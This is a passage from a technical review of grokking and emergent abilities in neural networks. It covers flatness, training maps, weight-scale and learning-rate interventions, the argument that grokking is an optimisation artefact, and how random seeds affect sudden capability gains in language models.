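Hu and colleagues conjecture that grokking results from a sharp loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights can raise the loss a lot. Earlier research had linked normalisation layers to smoother landscapes and small batches to flatter solutions. Hu and colleagues did not measure sharpness in their own runs, and both changes also have other effects on training, such as the extra weight decay per epoch.

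Later experiments on flatness give mixed support. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found that the flatness of the last layer in transformers learning modular arithmetic rose steeply at about the time generalisation began. Adding a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, even in ordinary image and language models, which do not usually grok. They therefore argue that flatness may be necessary for generalisation, although the penalty could also slow learning for other reasons.

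Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether reaching a flat minimum is enough to make a network generalise. Harwani used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. This steers training towards regions where the loss stays low nearby. On modular addition, with five seeds per setting, SAM without weight decay found much flatter solutions, but the networks still only memorised the training data. With weight decay, SAM made networks generalise in as little as a quarter of the epochs that weight decay alone needed. Since SAM computes two gradients per update, the reduction in computation is closer to a factor of two.

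Harwani also constructed two small networks to show why flatness may not distinguish memorising from generalising. The task is to multiply the first two bits of an input made up of +1s and −1s. One network has a separate unit for each training example, while the other has a unit for each of the four possible values of the first two bits. For ten-bit inputs, 20 training examples and the simplest choice of scale, the total curvature of the loss is 12 for both networks. The sum of the squared weights and biases is 1,840 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising network, even though the two are equally flat when measured by total curvature.

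Solutions can become sharper as they generalise. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), extending training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs greatly improved test accuracy and hardly changed the training loss, but the low-loss region around the solution became much smaller. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network generalises because it finds a flatter solution. Hu and colleagues' changes may still have helped by smoothing the landscape during training, since both of their recipes included the weight decay that SAM needed in Harwani's experiments.

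### Later training maps

A training map can fork because of differences between runs that have no visible effect on the loss. Hu and colleagues also mapped five public training runs of the language model BERT. At first, the average weight rose in two runs and fell in the other three, but all five ended with about the same average, and their loss fell at nearly the same rate throughout.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method on a larger scale, to 50 language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The maps were simple chains except for two seeds of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. These two runs had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their accuracy dropped.

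The time spent in each state predicted final accuracy with an R² of 0.99 for the largest model, but R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75 for the four smaller sizes. With five states and only ten runs, time shares unrelated to accuracy would still give an R² of about 0.44 on average, so the method's success depends heavily on the two outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues also applied maps fitted to the smaller models to the largest one. The maps from the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters also identified the two outliers, but the map from the 14-million-parameter model did not.

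The maps were less useful for prediction during training. Hu and colleagues had suggested evaluating training settings with little computation by measuring how much a few seeds differ early on. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, which was too late to save much computation. They also used the same training recipe for every seed of a given model size, so their maps don't establish whether more stable training would have prevented the two failures.

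## Other changes that remove or create the delay

Hu and colleagues' stabilised recipe greatly shortened the delay on modular addition, but it changed several things at once. Other researchers have made narrower changes to the size of the weights, the size of the updates or the optimiser. Nearly all measured the delay, but few measured abruptness or the spread across seeds. These missing measurements matter for the argument that grokking is only an artefact of poor optimisation.

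### Larger initial weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) produced grokking on images, text and molecules by making the initial weights larger.

They first measured how the loss depends on the norm of the weights (their overall size) by training networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, forming an L-shaped curve. Test loss was lowest at intermediate norms, forming a U. A network that starts with a large norm can therefore fit its training data straight away but generalises only after weight decay has reduced the norm. Truong and colleagues' later norm-separation law is based on this idea.

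The usual MNIST training set has 60,000 images, and networks with standard initial weights don't grok on it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark cut the set to 1,000 images and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. The network then fitted its training data quickly but improved on the test images only much later. They used squared error, and the effect was milder with the usual logarithmic loss.

On 1,000 film reviews, a network with initial weights six times the standard size fitted its data within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. The improvement was less sharp than on arithmetic. The larger weights may not be the only cause of the delay, because that network also had a weight decay of 1, while the one with standard weights had none. The molecule experiment is better evidence because neither network had weight decay. Only the one with tripled initial weights showed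 a late, sharp drop in test loss, at around step 10,000.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark nearly removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer for addition modulo 113. They made its initial weights 20% smaller and held the weight norm constant throughout training, and training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

*Omnigrok* proposes that arithmetic networks grok with standard starting weights, while image networks don't, because their inputs are represented differently. Memorising answers takes large weights when the numbers' positions are scattered, but smaller weights are enough once the positions are well ordered. A starting size that suits memorising is therefore too large for the rule. The raw pixels of photographs or digits are already a fairly good representation, so the weight sizes needed for memorising and for generalising are similar.

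Manning-Coe and colleagues later found thresholds that fit this account. Their network for addition modulo 113 began to grok when its initial weights were about 0.4 times the standard size, while their network for the Ising model of magnets needed weights about 3 times the standard size. At the standard size, the addition network therefore grokked and the Ising network learned in the ordinary way. The networks also differed in design, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

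### Raising the learning rate at a chosen moment

Small weights may help for another reason, which is that each update then changes the network more. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this through the effective learning rate, which measures the size of an update relative to the size of the weights:

effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖ for Adam, and η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent

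where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. The formulas are exact when multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, which is roughly the case in networks with many normalisation layers. An update of a given length then turns a long vector of weights through a smaller angle than a short one. In plain gradient descent the norm counts twice, because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. Halving the norm therefore doubles the effective learning rate under Adam and quadruples it under gradient descent.

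On this view, weight decay and a higher learning rate are partly interchangeable. To separate the two, Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 117 with 20% of the pairs, at many learning rates and weight decays. They let the weight norm vary in half of the experiment and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in the other half. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently across seeds, while the others did so only with heavy weight decay. This is some of the most direct evidence that one change can reduce both the delay and the spread across seeds, although they show this in learning curves and don't quantify the spread.

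The benefit of fixing the weight norm depends on the architecture. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, the rescaled networks failed to generalise at all. Layer normalisation made the inputs to the attention mechanism much larger, so attention concentrated on a few inputs and became hard to adjust. Networks can normally compensate by shrinking their attention weights, but fixing the norm prevents this. Generalisation returned when the researchers applied weight decay to the layer normalisation's scaling factors.

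They used this last version to trigger generalisation at chosen times. They first trained the network at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised the rate over 1,000 steps and let it decline again. A peak of 0.01 led to generalisation, even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate, but a peak of 0.001 did not. The higher peak also changed the network's internal features much more, as measured by which units switched on for which inputs.

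The experimenter thus controlled the delay almost completely by choosing when to raise the learning rate. Since the same network could generalise early or late, a long plateau need not be a period of preparation. Some plateaus are, however. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the circuit formed during the plateau, at a learning rate high enough for this to happen.

### An architecture gap that tuning shrank and then widened

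Poor settings can also distort comparisons between networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer feed-forward network on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs. In an early estimate, the transformer's delay was 2.18 times the feed-forward network's, but the transformer's weight decay and learning rate were poor choices. Manir and Rupa then repeated the comparison twice, with five seeds per network.

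| Settings | Feed-forward delay (steps) | Transformer delay (steps) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | – | – | 2.18 |
| Customary weight decay for each network | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Best weight decay found for each network | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |

The paper's abstract gives the ratio of 1.11 and concludes that the gap largely disappears, but the main text calls 1.90 the definitive figure. Neither ratio settles whether a gap remains. In the last comparison, the means differ by 24,000 steps, only about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference, so the two architectures could be equally fast.

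Tuning also left the transformer's average delay unchanged. Manir and Rupa chose its weight decay of 5 because the delay averaged 24,000 steps over three trial seeds, compared with 44,000 at a weight decay of 1. Over five seeds, the delay at the chosen value averaged 50,800 steps, the same as before tuning. When delays vary this much, the best of six settings on three seeds probably did well partly by luck. The ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.90 entirely because the feed-forward network's delay fell by 41%.

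As the mean delay fell, its standard deviation across seeds grew as a share of the mean, from 12% to 24% for the feed-forward network and from 44% to 76% for the transformer. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these results show no sign that the settings with the shortest delay also make runs more alike.

The treatment of failed runs affects the conclusions of Manir and Rupa's study. They used three to five seeds per configuration and excluded runs that never grokked from the averages, but reported how many there were. In their test of depth, the average delay was 72,000 steps for two-layer networks and 33,333 for eight-layer networks, so the deeper ones look twice as fast. But one of the five two-layer runs and two of the five eight-layer runs failed to grok within the 400,000-step limit. If the failures count as slower than every success, the median delay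 is 32,000 steps for two layers and 48,000 for eight, so the deeper networks look slower. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the eight-layer network was wider and had layer normalisation and residual connections.

### An optimiser that moves equally in all directions

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* takes its name from a new optimiser that nearly removes the plateau. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that the gradient for one layer is a matrix, which they split into a sum of simple patterns:

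G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each product uvᵀ is a direction in which the layer's weights can change, and each s is the strength of the gradient in that direction. Ordinary gradient descent moves faster in directions where s is larger. If learning the rule depends on a direction where s is small, the network can fit its training data long before it learns the rule. The new optimiser sets every s to 1, so it moves equally fast in all these directions.

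A model with one strong and one weak feature shows how much this could matter. If the weak feature has variance ε and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the error in that feature's weight by 1 − ηε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. A closely related method that corrects for the variance multiplies the error by 1 − η instead, which halves it in about 7 steps.

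On addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs as training data, a two-layer network needed 5,392 epochs to reach 95% test accuracy with ordinary training and 116 with the new optimiser. Each epoch took longer because splitting the matrix is slow, but the total time still fell from 157 seconds to 11. On sparse parity with 4 relevant bits among 50, the number of epochs fell from 5,273 to 254. In the *Omnigrok* set-up for MNIST, the optimiser reached 85% accuracy in 700 steps instead of 43,100. With a transformer on modular multiplication, the optimiser was very unstable until Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob used an approximate version that kept only the 36 main directions.

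Part of the speed-up may come from larger steps rather than from equalising the directions. Setting every s to 1 also fixes the overall size of the update, so the new optimiser keeps taking full-sized steps after the network has fitted its training data, when the ordinary gradient is close to zero. That amounts to a large increase in the effective learning rate, which Lyle and colleagues found can be enough to set off generalisation. A simpler variant, which only divides each column of the gradient by its length, also keeps the steps large, and it cut the number of epochs from 5,392 to 328. But this variant never reached 95% on the parity task with 4 relevant bits, so large steps are probably not the whole explanation. A useful control would scale the whole gradient up to the same size without equalising its directions.

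Several other optimisers shorten the delay. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compared three of them with ordinary training on four tasks, including MNIST, modular addition and sparse parity. The three were Prieto and colleagues' orthogonal-gradient optimiser; Grokfast, which amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient; and GrokAlign, which gave the largest speed-up. The comparison used a paired t-test on the number of epochs to grokking, which is a good way to detect a change in the average but doesn't test whether the spread changed.

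### Which property each change affected

The evidence is very uneven across the three properties.

| Change | Delay | Abruptness | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger initial weights on ordinary data | Created | Sharp for molecules, less so for film reviews | Not reported |
| Smaller initial weights and a fixed norm on modular addition | Almost removed | Not reported | Not reported |
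| Periodic rescaling of the weights, no layer normalisation | Shortened | Not reported | Reduced, but without a figure |
| Raising the learning rate during training | Ended at a chosen time | Not reported | Not reported |
| Best weight decay, feed-forward network | Cut by 41% | Not reported | Rose from 12% to 24% of the mean |
| Best weight decay, transformer | Same average | Not reported | Rose from 44% to 76% of the mean |
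| Equal movement in all directions | Plateau almost removed | Not reported | Not reported |

### The case that grokking is an artefact

If so many changes can remove the delay, perhaps it reveals little about learning. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this case in 2023, when he called grokking "probably a not-particularly-important optimization artifact". His argument has five steps:

1. The right training settings can remove grokking completely.
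2. Grokking therefore needs a moderately bad set-up, bad enough that the network starts by memorising, but with some weak regularisation that eventually corrects the mistake.
3. Networks don't normally grok on MNIST because researchers have tuned their settings for it extensively. They grok on arithmetic because nobody has done the same there.
4. Developers of very advanced AI will presumably use a good set-up.
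5. Findings about grokking are therefore unlikely to carry over to such systems.

The first step has strong support. Pope relied on *Omnigrok* and the map of four outcomes, and later work has added evidence from the orthogonal-gradient optimiser, timed increases in learning rate and the equalised gradient. But not every kind of tuning is enough. Even with its best weight decay, Manir and Rupa's feed-forward network had a delay of 26,800 steps after fitting its data in about 2,000.

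Pope's experiment does not support this step. He reported that he could fully avoid grokking on modular arithmetic by training with full batches, a low learning rate, a 64-bit loss calculation and no weight decay. The network still memorised the training data, but he later explained that it had not generalised within 30,000 steps. His result does support the second step, because the network generalised within the same number of steps when trained on smaller batches, which act as weak regularisation.

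Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to discard 98% of the MNIST images and enlarge the weights to produce grokking, while modular addition needs neither change. History may explain part of this difference, but the task also matters because it determines which settings cause a delay. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' experiments, the threshold for the initial scale was 0.4 for one task and 3 for the other, so a scale of 1 is too large for the first but fine for the second.

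This also weakens step four. A system that learns many skills at once has a single set of training settings, which can be good on average but bad for some of the skills. Those skills could then arrive late even if the overall tuning is good. The argument depends on this not happening in practice, which is an empirical question.

### From "removable" to "uninformative"

The largest gap is between the first four steps and the fifth. A delay in generalisation could depend on the settings even if the process that ends it is common to many settings. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until a speck of dust makes it freeze. The delay depends on the dust, but studying how the ice then forms still teaches us about freezing. To show that grokking reveals nothing general, one would have to show that the process that ends the delay also changes with the settings.

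On modular addition, networks mostly learn the same kind of solution with or without the delay. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared networks that had grokked with networks that had learned steadily, and found that units in both responded mainly to a single frequency. Their measure of this concentration, which is 0.5 for a unit that uses just the sine and cosine of one frequency, averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. Manir and Rupa found something similar when they changed the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. The delay was 26,000 steps with GELU, a smooth function, and 80,000 with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In both cases, the five strongest frequencies held about 75% of the energy in the learned number codes. These figures come from one seed each, but they fit the idea that a faster transition can lead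 to the same kind of solution.

Learning can still be abrupt without the delay, as it was in Nanda and colleagues' five-digit addition. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, found the same pattern in a two-layer transformer trained to predict repeated stretches in sequences of random symbols. Its loss dropped suddenly when it trained on unlimited fresh data, and it showed clear grokking when it had only 512 training examples. They concluded that an abrupt change appears as grokking when data are limited and regularisation is strong. Barak and colleagues' sudden drops on sparse parity, which persisted across thousands of combinations of settings, also suggest that the abrupt change needs explaining even when the delay is removed.

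Lyle and colleagues also studied image classification. A network that trains first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often ends up less accurate than one that had all the data from the start. Raising the effective learning rate when the new data arrived closed this gap, across five seeds and with as little as 10% of the data in the first stage. In both grokking and image classification, the intervention seems to work by letting the network replace features it would otherwise keep. If so, grokking experiments helped identify a remedy for a common practical problem.

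This reply is limited because similar features don't imply an identical network. Some of Manning-Coe and colleagues' steadily trained networks lost only 5% of their accuracy when 95% of their weights were removed, and were five times as compressible as any that had grokked. In those extreme cases, the single-frequency pattern was breaking down. On the modular tasks, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's optimiser took networks to a different region of weight space from ordinary training. However, different weights can carry out the same calculation, for instance when two units swap places.

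What happens during the plateau also varies between tasks. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition networks, the frequencies became steadily sharper while accuracy was flat. In their Ising networks, the features hardly changed and the weights shrank towards zero, so the explanation of hidden progress in addition does not apply to them.

Some models grok even though they have no features to discover. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) found the delay in models that only take weighted sums of their inputs, and Xu, Vardi and Safran later found it in ridge regression. Pope's argument is strongest in these cases, because they show that the familiar training and test curves are weak evidence that a network has found a rule. Only inspecting the network, as Nanda and colleagues did, can show what it has learned.

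Pope's conclusion was also milder than the word "artefact" suggests. He accepted that grokking might be related to generalisation, and doubted only that studying it would be more fruitful than studying ordinary image or language models. None of the experiments above refutes this doubt.

### Good training by what standard?

In the second step of the argument, a set-up counts as bad because it leads to grokking. If that is the only reason, the claim that grokking comes from bad set-ups is true by definition. Avoiding this requires a standard of good training that doesn't refer to the delay, and most of these experiments don't provide one. Manir and Rupa picked the weight decay with the shortest delay. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switched their optimiser off once accuracy on validation data was high enough. Both choices are reasonable, but they depend on knowing when the network generalises, which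 nobody knows at the start of a new problem.

Shortening the delay is a poor goal, because slower memorising also shortens it. A network that fits its training data at step 1,000 and generalises at step 10,000 has a delay of 9,000 steps. One that fits at step 11,000 and generalises at step 12,000 has a delay of only 1,000 steps, but it takes longer to become useful. The setting with the shortest delay can also be close to one at which training fails. Manir and Rupa's feed-forward network did best at a weight decay of 0.001, but at 0.002 it could no longer fit its training data.

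The total time or computation needed to reach a given test accuracy is a fairer standard, and it supports the artefact argument fairly well. An optimiser that reaches that accuracy in 11 seconds instead of 157 is better for that task, however the delay is interpreted. But a method that meets this standard on arithmetic can fail on other tasks. StableMax, for example, lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

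Choosing the settings on one task and testing them on another gives some protection against this. Manir and Rupa selected weight decays on addition and then used them for multiplication modulo 97. All ten runs generalised and still showed grokking, with average delays of 24,800 steps for the feed-forward network and 35,200 for the transformer.

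## Seeds and sudden capability gains in language models

Researchers have reported many sudden gains in the abilities of language models, but they use the term for two different observations.

A sudden capability gain in language models can be a jump across model sizes or a jump during training. Researchers find the first kind by testing separate, fully trained networks and seeing that the small ones fail at a task while the large ones succeed. In the second kind, which includes grokking, a single network fails at one checkpoint and succeeds a little later. Either can happen without the other. For example, if models of every size learned a skill abruptly at step 50,000 and trained for 100,000 steps, each would show a jump during training, but there would be no jump across sizes.

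When models of different sizes are trained for the same number of steps, abrupt gains during training can look like an abrupt gain from increasing model size. Suppose a small model always learns some skill abruptly, at a step that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50,000 and 250,000, depending on the seed. If training stops at step 143,000, about 47% of runs will have the skill. If a larger model learns it in half as many steps, all its runs will have it by step 125,000. In a graph of final performance, the skill would seem to require the larger model, even though every run of the small model would learn it by step 250,000.

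### Real thresholds or all-or-nothing scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which performance jumped as models got larger. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models couldn't have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights and about five times as much computation before their accuracy jumped.

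The training recipe also affects the model size at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues report that Gopher models first scored above chance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, at 280 billion weights, while Chinchilla did so at 70 billion with a similar amount of computation. They accept that an ability does not require a fixed model size, and add that developers were probably not yet training language models optimally.

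In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute sudden capability gains to the way researchers score answers. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Suppose a model has to write a 40-digit number and earns a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit it scores 67%, and at 99.9% it scores 96%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden gain.

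Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found the loss on the correct answer was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long string without an error.

A multiple-choice score is still all-or-nothing for each question, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared it with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model assigned to the right choice. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right choice and 0 for the rest). On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, all three measures stayed flat until the model's general training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. All-or-nothing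 scoring alone therefore doesn't explain the flat stretch. But a bend in a continuous curve is weaker evidence of a sudden gain than a jump would be, because performance may rise gradually after the bend.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a yes-or-no score but gradually under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. But both sides usually use a single training run at each model size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

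### Hundreds of seeds at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the seed directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers backwards, so that each carry was available when it was needed, and received hints marking the position of each digit. The researchers varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers, with 200 seeds at each size. In a second task, with 250 seeds per size, networks trained to count upwards through sequences of up to 30 numbers were tested on sequences of 60.

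At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer problems and one of networks that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high. But the share of addition runs that passed 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was a sudden improvement between two and three layers.

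A gradual change in the probability of success can look like a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and that a researcher trains one network at each. There is a 57% chance of one clean jump, with failures at all the smaller sizes and successes at all the larger ones. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 41% chance that a larger network will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which would look like an ability that comes and goes.

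Zhao and colleagues also drew such curves from their own runs. To find the sharpest and the straightest, they used two scores from earlier research:

- **Breakthroughness** is the total rise divided by the root of the *median* squared change between neighbouring sizes.
- **Linearity** is the total rise divided by the root of the *mean* squared change.

If accuracy rises from 2% to 4%, 5%, 93% and then 95%, breakthroughness is about 47 and linearity about 2. If it rises from 2% to 95% in four nearly equal steps, both scores are about 4. On the counting task, seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the most linear gain.

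This comparison is less informative than the clusters. Zhao and colleagues point out that networks of different sizes have unrelated initial weights even when they share a seed number. Each curve is therefore a set of independent runs, and the two curves they show are the extremes of 250. The full distributions don't depend on this selection and are much better evidence that chance can determine where a jump appears.

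Size also had a real effect. No one-layer network, whatever its width or seed, learned to count beyond the trained length, though these networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had practised. On addition, a sizeable number of runs first succeeded at two heads per layer or at three layers. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most seeds succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

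When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting networks, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better as width increased.

### Whether the clusters come from the score

Scoring whole 40-digit answers could exaggerate the gap between two seeds, just as it can between two model sizes. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. For each test problem, they took the largest loss on any single token (here a small piece of the answer, such as a digit) and averaged these values over the test set. The clusters on addition remained. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a visible group.

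A sceptic could object that the largest loss is continuous but not linear, and Schaeffer and colleagues' argument covers nonlinear measures as well as discontinuous ones. The largest loss depends entirely on the worst token, so two networks that differ on a single digit can look far apart. Zhao and colleagues chose it because errors are rare and an ordinary average would obscure them. That is a reasonable choice for judging whether an answer is usable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

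Their experiment with a real language model does better, because it used the ordinary loss on the test questions.

### Restarting the top of a trained model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took the openly available model Qwen2.5 and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. Each new set of random weights stood in for a new seed, and they used 80 sets per mixture for the smaller version of the model, which has half a billion weights.

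When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 runs scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10% MMLU data, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The two groups therefore differ mostly in whether they answered with one of the offered choices. Only the runs well above 25% had also recovered some of the knowledge.

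The loss on the test questions also fell into clusters across seeds at the 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, and found p < 0.001. The distribution of the general training loss had only one peak, so the seeds that failed on MMLU could look normal to someone monitoring the training loss.

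The larger version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored around chance or better on the 10% mixture in every run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. Some of the smaller model's failed runs might have succeeded with more training. The comparison also uses fewer runs than the main text suggests, since an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model instead of 80.

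These experiments show that the random weights near the output alone can determine whether a model succeeds or fails, even when all the lower layers start out identical. They can't show how often this happens in pretraining from scratch, because the lower layers already contained most of what the model needed, so the networks were recovering an ability rather than acquiring it. Results might vary more across seeds in ordinary pretraining, where the lower layers also start out random, or they might vary less, because pretraining lasts far longer and doesn't begin by backpropagating errors from a random output layer through trained layers.

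Zhao and colleagues trained one kind of language model from scratch on artificial English sentences. The task was to turn statements into questions. Changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?" fits two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where English speakers move the second auxiliary, "does". The questions in the training data fit both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour one or the other.

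With 80 seeds per setting, many networks followed one rule almost perfectly and failed completely when judged by the other. When 10% of the other sentences had the structure that favours the English rule, average accuracy on the deciding cases jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but some networks still scored 0%. Even when all of these sentences had that structure, some networks learned the wrong rule. Larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still varied. When 90% of the sentences had that structure, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and a few scored 0%.

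This spread differs in kind from the one in grokking. A network that has settled on the wrong rule isn't necessarily just late to learn the right one, and after 600,000 training steps there is little reason to expect more training to help.

### Ten seeds followed through training

Zhao and colleagues compared finished networks, so they could not see when each one succeeded. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for that moment in Pythia, a family of language models with many public checkpoints. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

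In Baherwani and colleagues' main task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it has to supply. They counted the ability as present if the right number was the model's most probable next token, and searched the checkpoints for the first success.

At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned the task in 143,000 steps, but all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million weights. The ability appeared at different steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, also stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise took less than 1% of training. Results were similar for repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives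 something.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues looked at the attention heads. At each position in the text, a head spreads its attention over the earlier positions and copies information from them in proportion. Its output is

S × V

where S holds the attention weights and V the information available at each position. The researchers took S from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted it into the checkpoint just before, leaving V and all the weights as they were. They did this one head at a time and picked the 16 heads that raised the probability of the right answer the most. Inserting the later patterns for all 16 together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the number task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the place from which the answer could be copied.

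This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the earlier network succeeded without further training. Everything else it needed must already have been in place, much as hidden progress precedes the rise in accuracy on sparse parity. But the test covers only the last 1,000 steps before the jump, so it doesn't show how long the other parts had been in place. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery. Inserting the patterns of 16 random heads would show how much of the recovery depends on that choice.

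Testing only one prompt also makes an ability look more sudden than it may be. Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different steps. In the largest models, the most important attention heads for two such examples overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, though in one seed the overlap was only 1.4 times chance. This analysis included only the seven of ten seeds that solved every example, although all ten had solved the original prompt. The share of seeds that succeed therefore depends on how many examples each has to solve.

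Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each output bit was the parity of 3 bits out of 16. The loss fell abruptly as the network learned each output bit, and different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores for the right positions, the plateaus disappeared. In another task, networks had to find a few relevant cells among 512. They made no progress in 10,000 steps without help, but began to learn after about 100 steps with the same kind of help. So on these tasks, most of the delay comes from learning which positions to attend to.

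More attention heads sped up this search. A possible reason comes from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024). An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The researchers trained a small transformer on a task that needs such heads, leaving only one of its eight second-layer heads on in each run. All the runs had the same initial weights, and each head could learn the task alone, but some took longer than others. The full network learned it sooner. A model with more heads has more chances that one of them starts in a favourable position, which would make success earlier and more reliable across seeds.

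The same experiments suggest that the jump has gradual causes. Holding parts of the network fixed throughout training separated three components. Each developed smoothly, and only their combination produced a sudden drop in loss.

### Stable averages in the same models

Baherwani and colleagues found such variable timing in the same Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues described as largely stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured average accuracy on several benchmarks and found that it differed little between seeds at the same model size, apart from the two runs with loss spikes. Performance began to improve at around step 1,000 at every size.

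The two findings are compatible because an average over many questions can be stable while the individual answers vary. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model trained with any given seed has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. Accuracy would then have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points between seeds, even though a model trained with one seed would have learned only about half of the questions learned by a model trained with another.

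Van der Wal and colleagues found some of this variation when they compared the answers of models trained with different seeds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular choices, two models would then give the same answer about 62% of the time. Models with nearly the same score therefore often answered different questions correctly.

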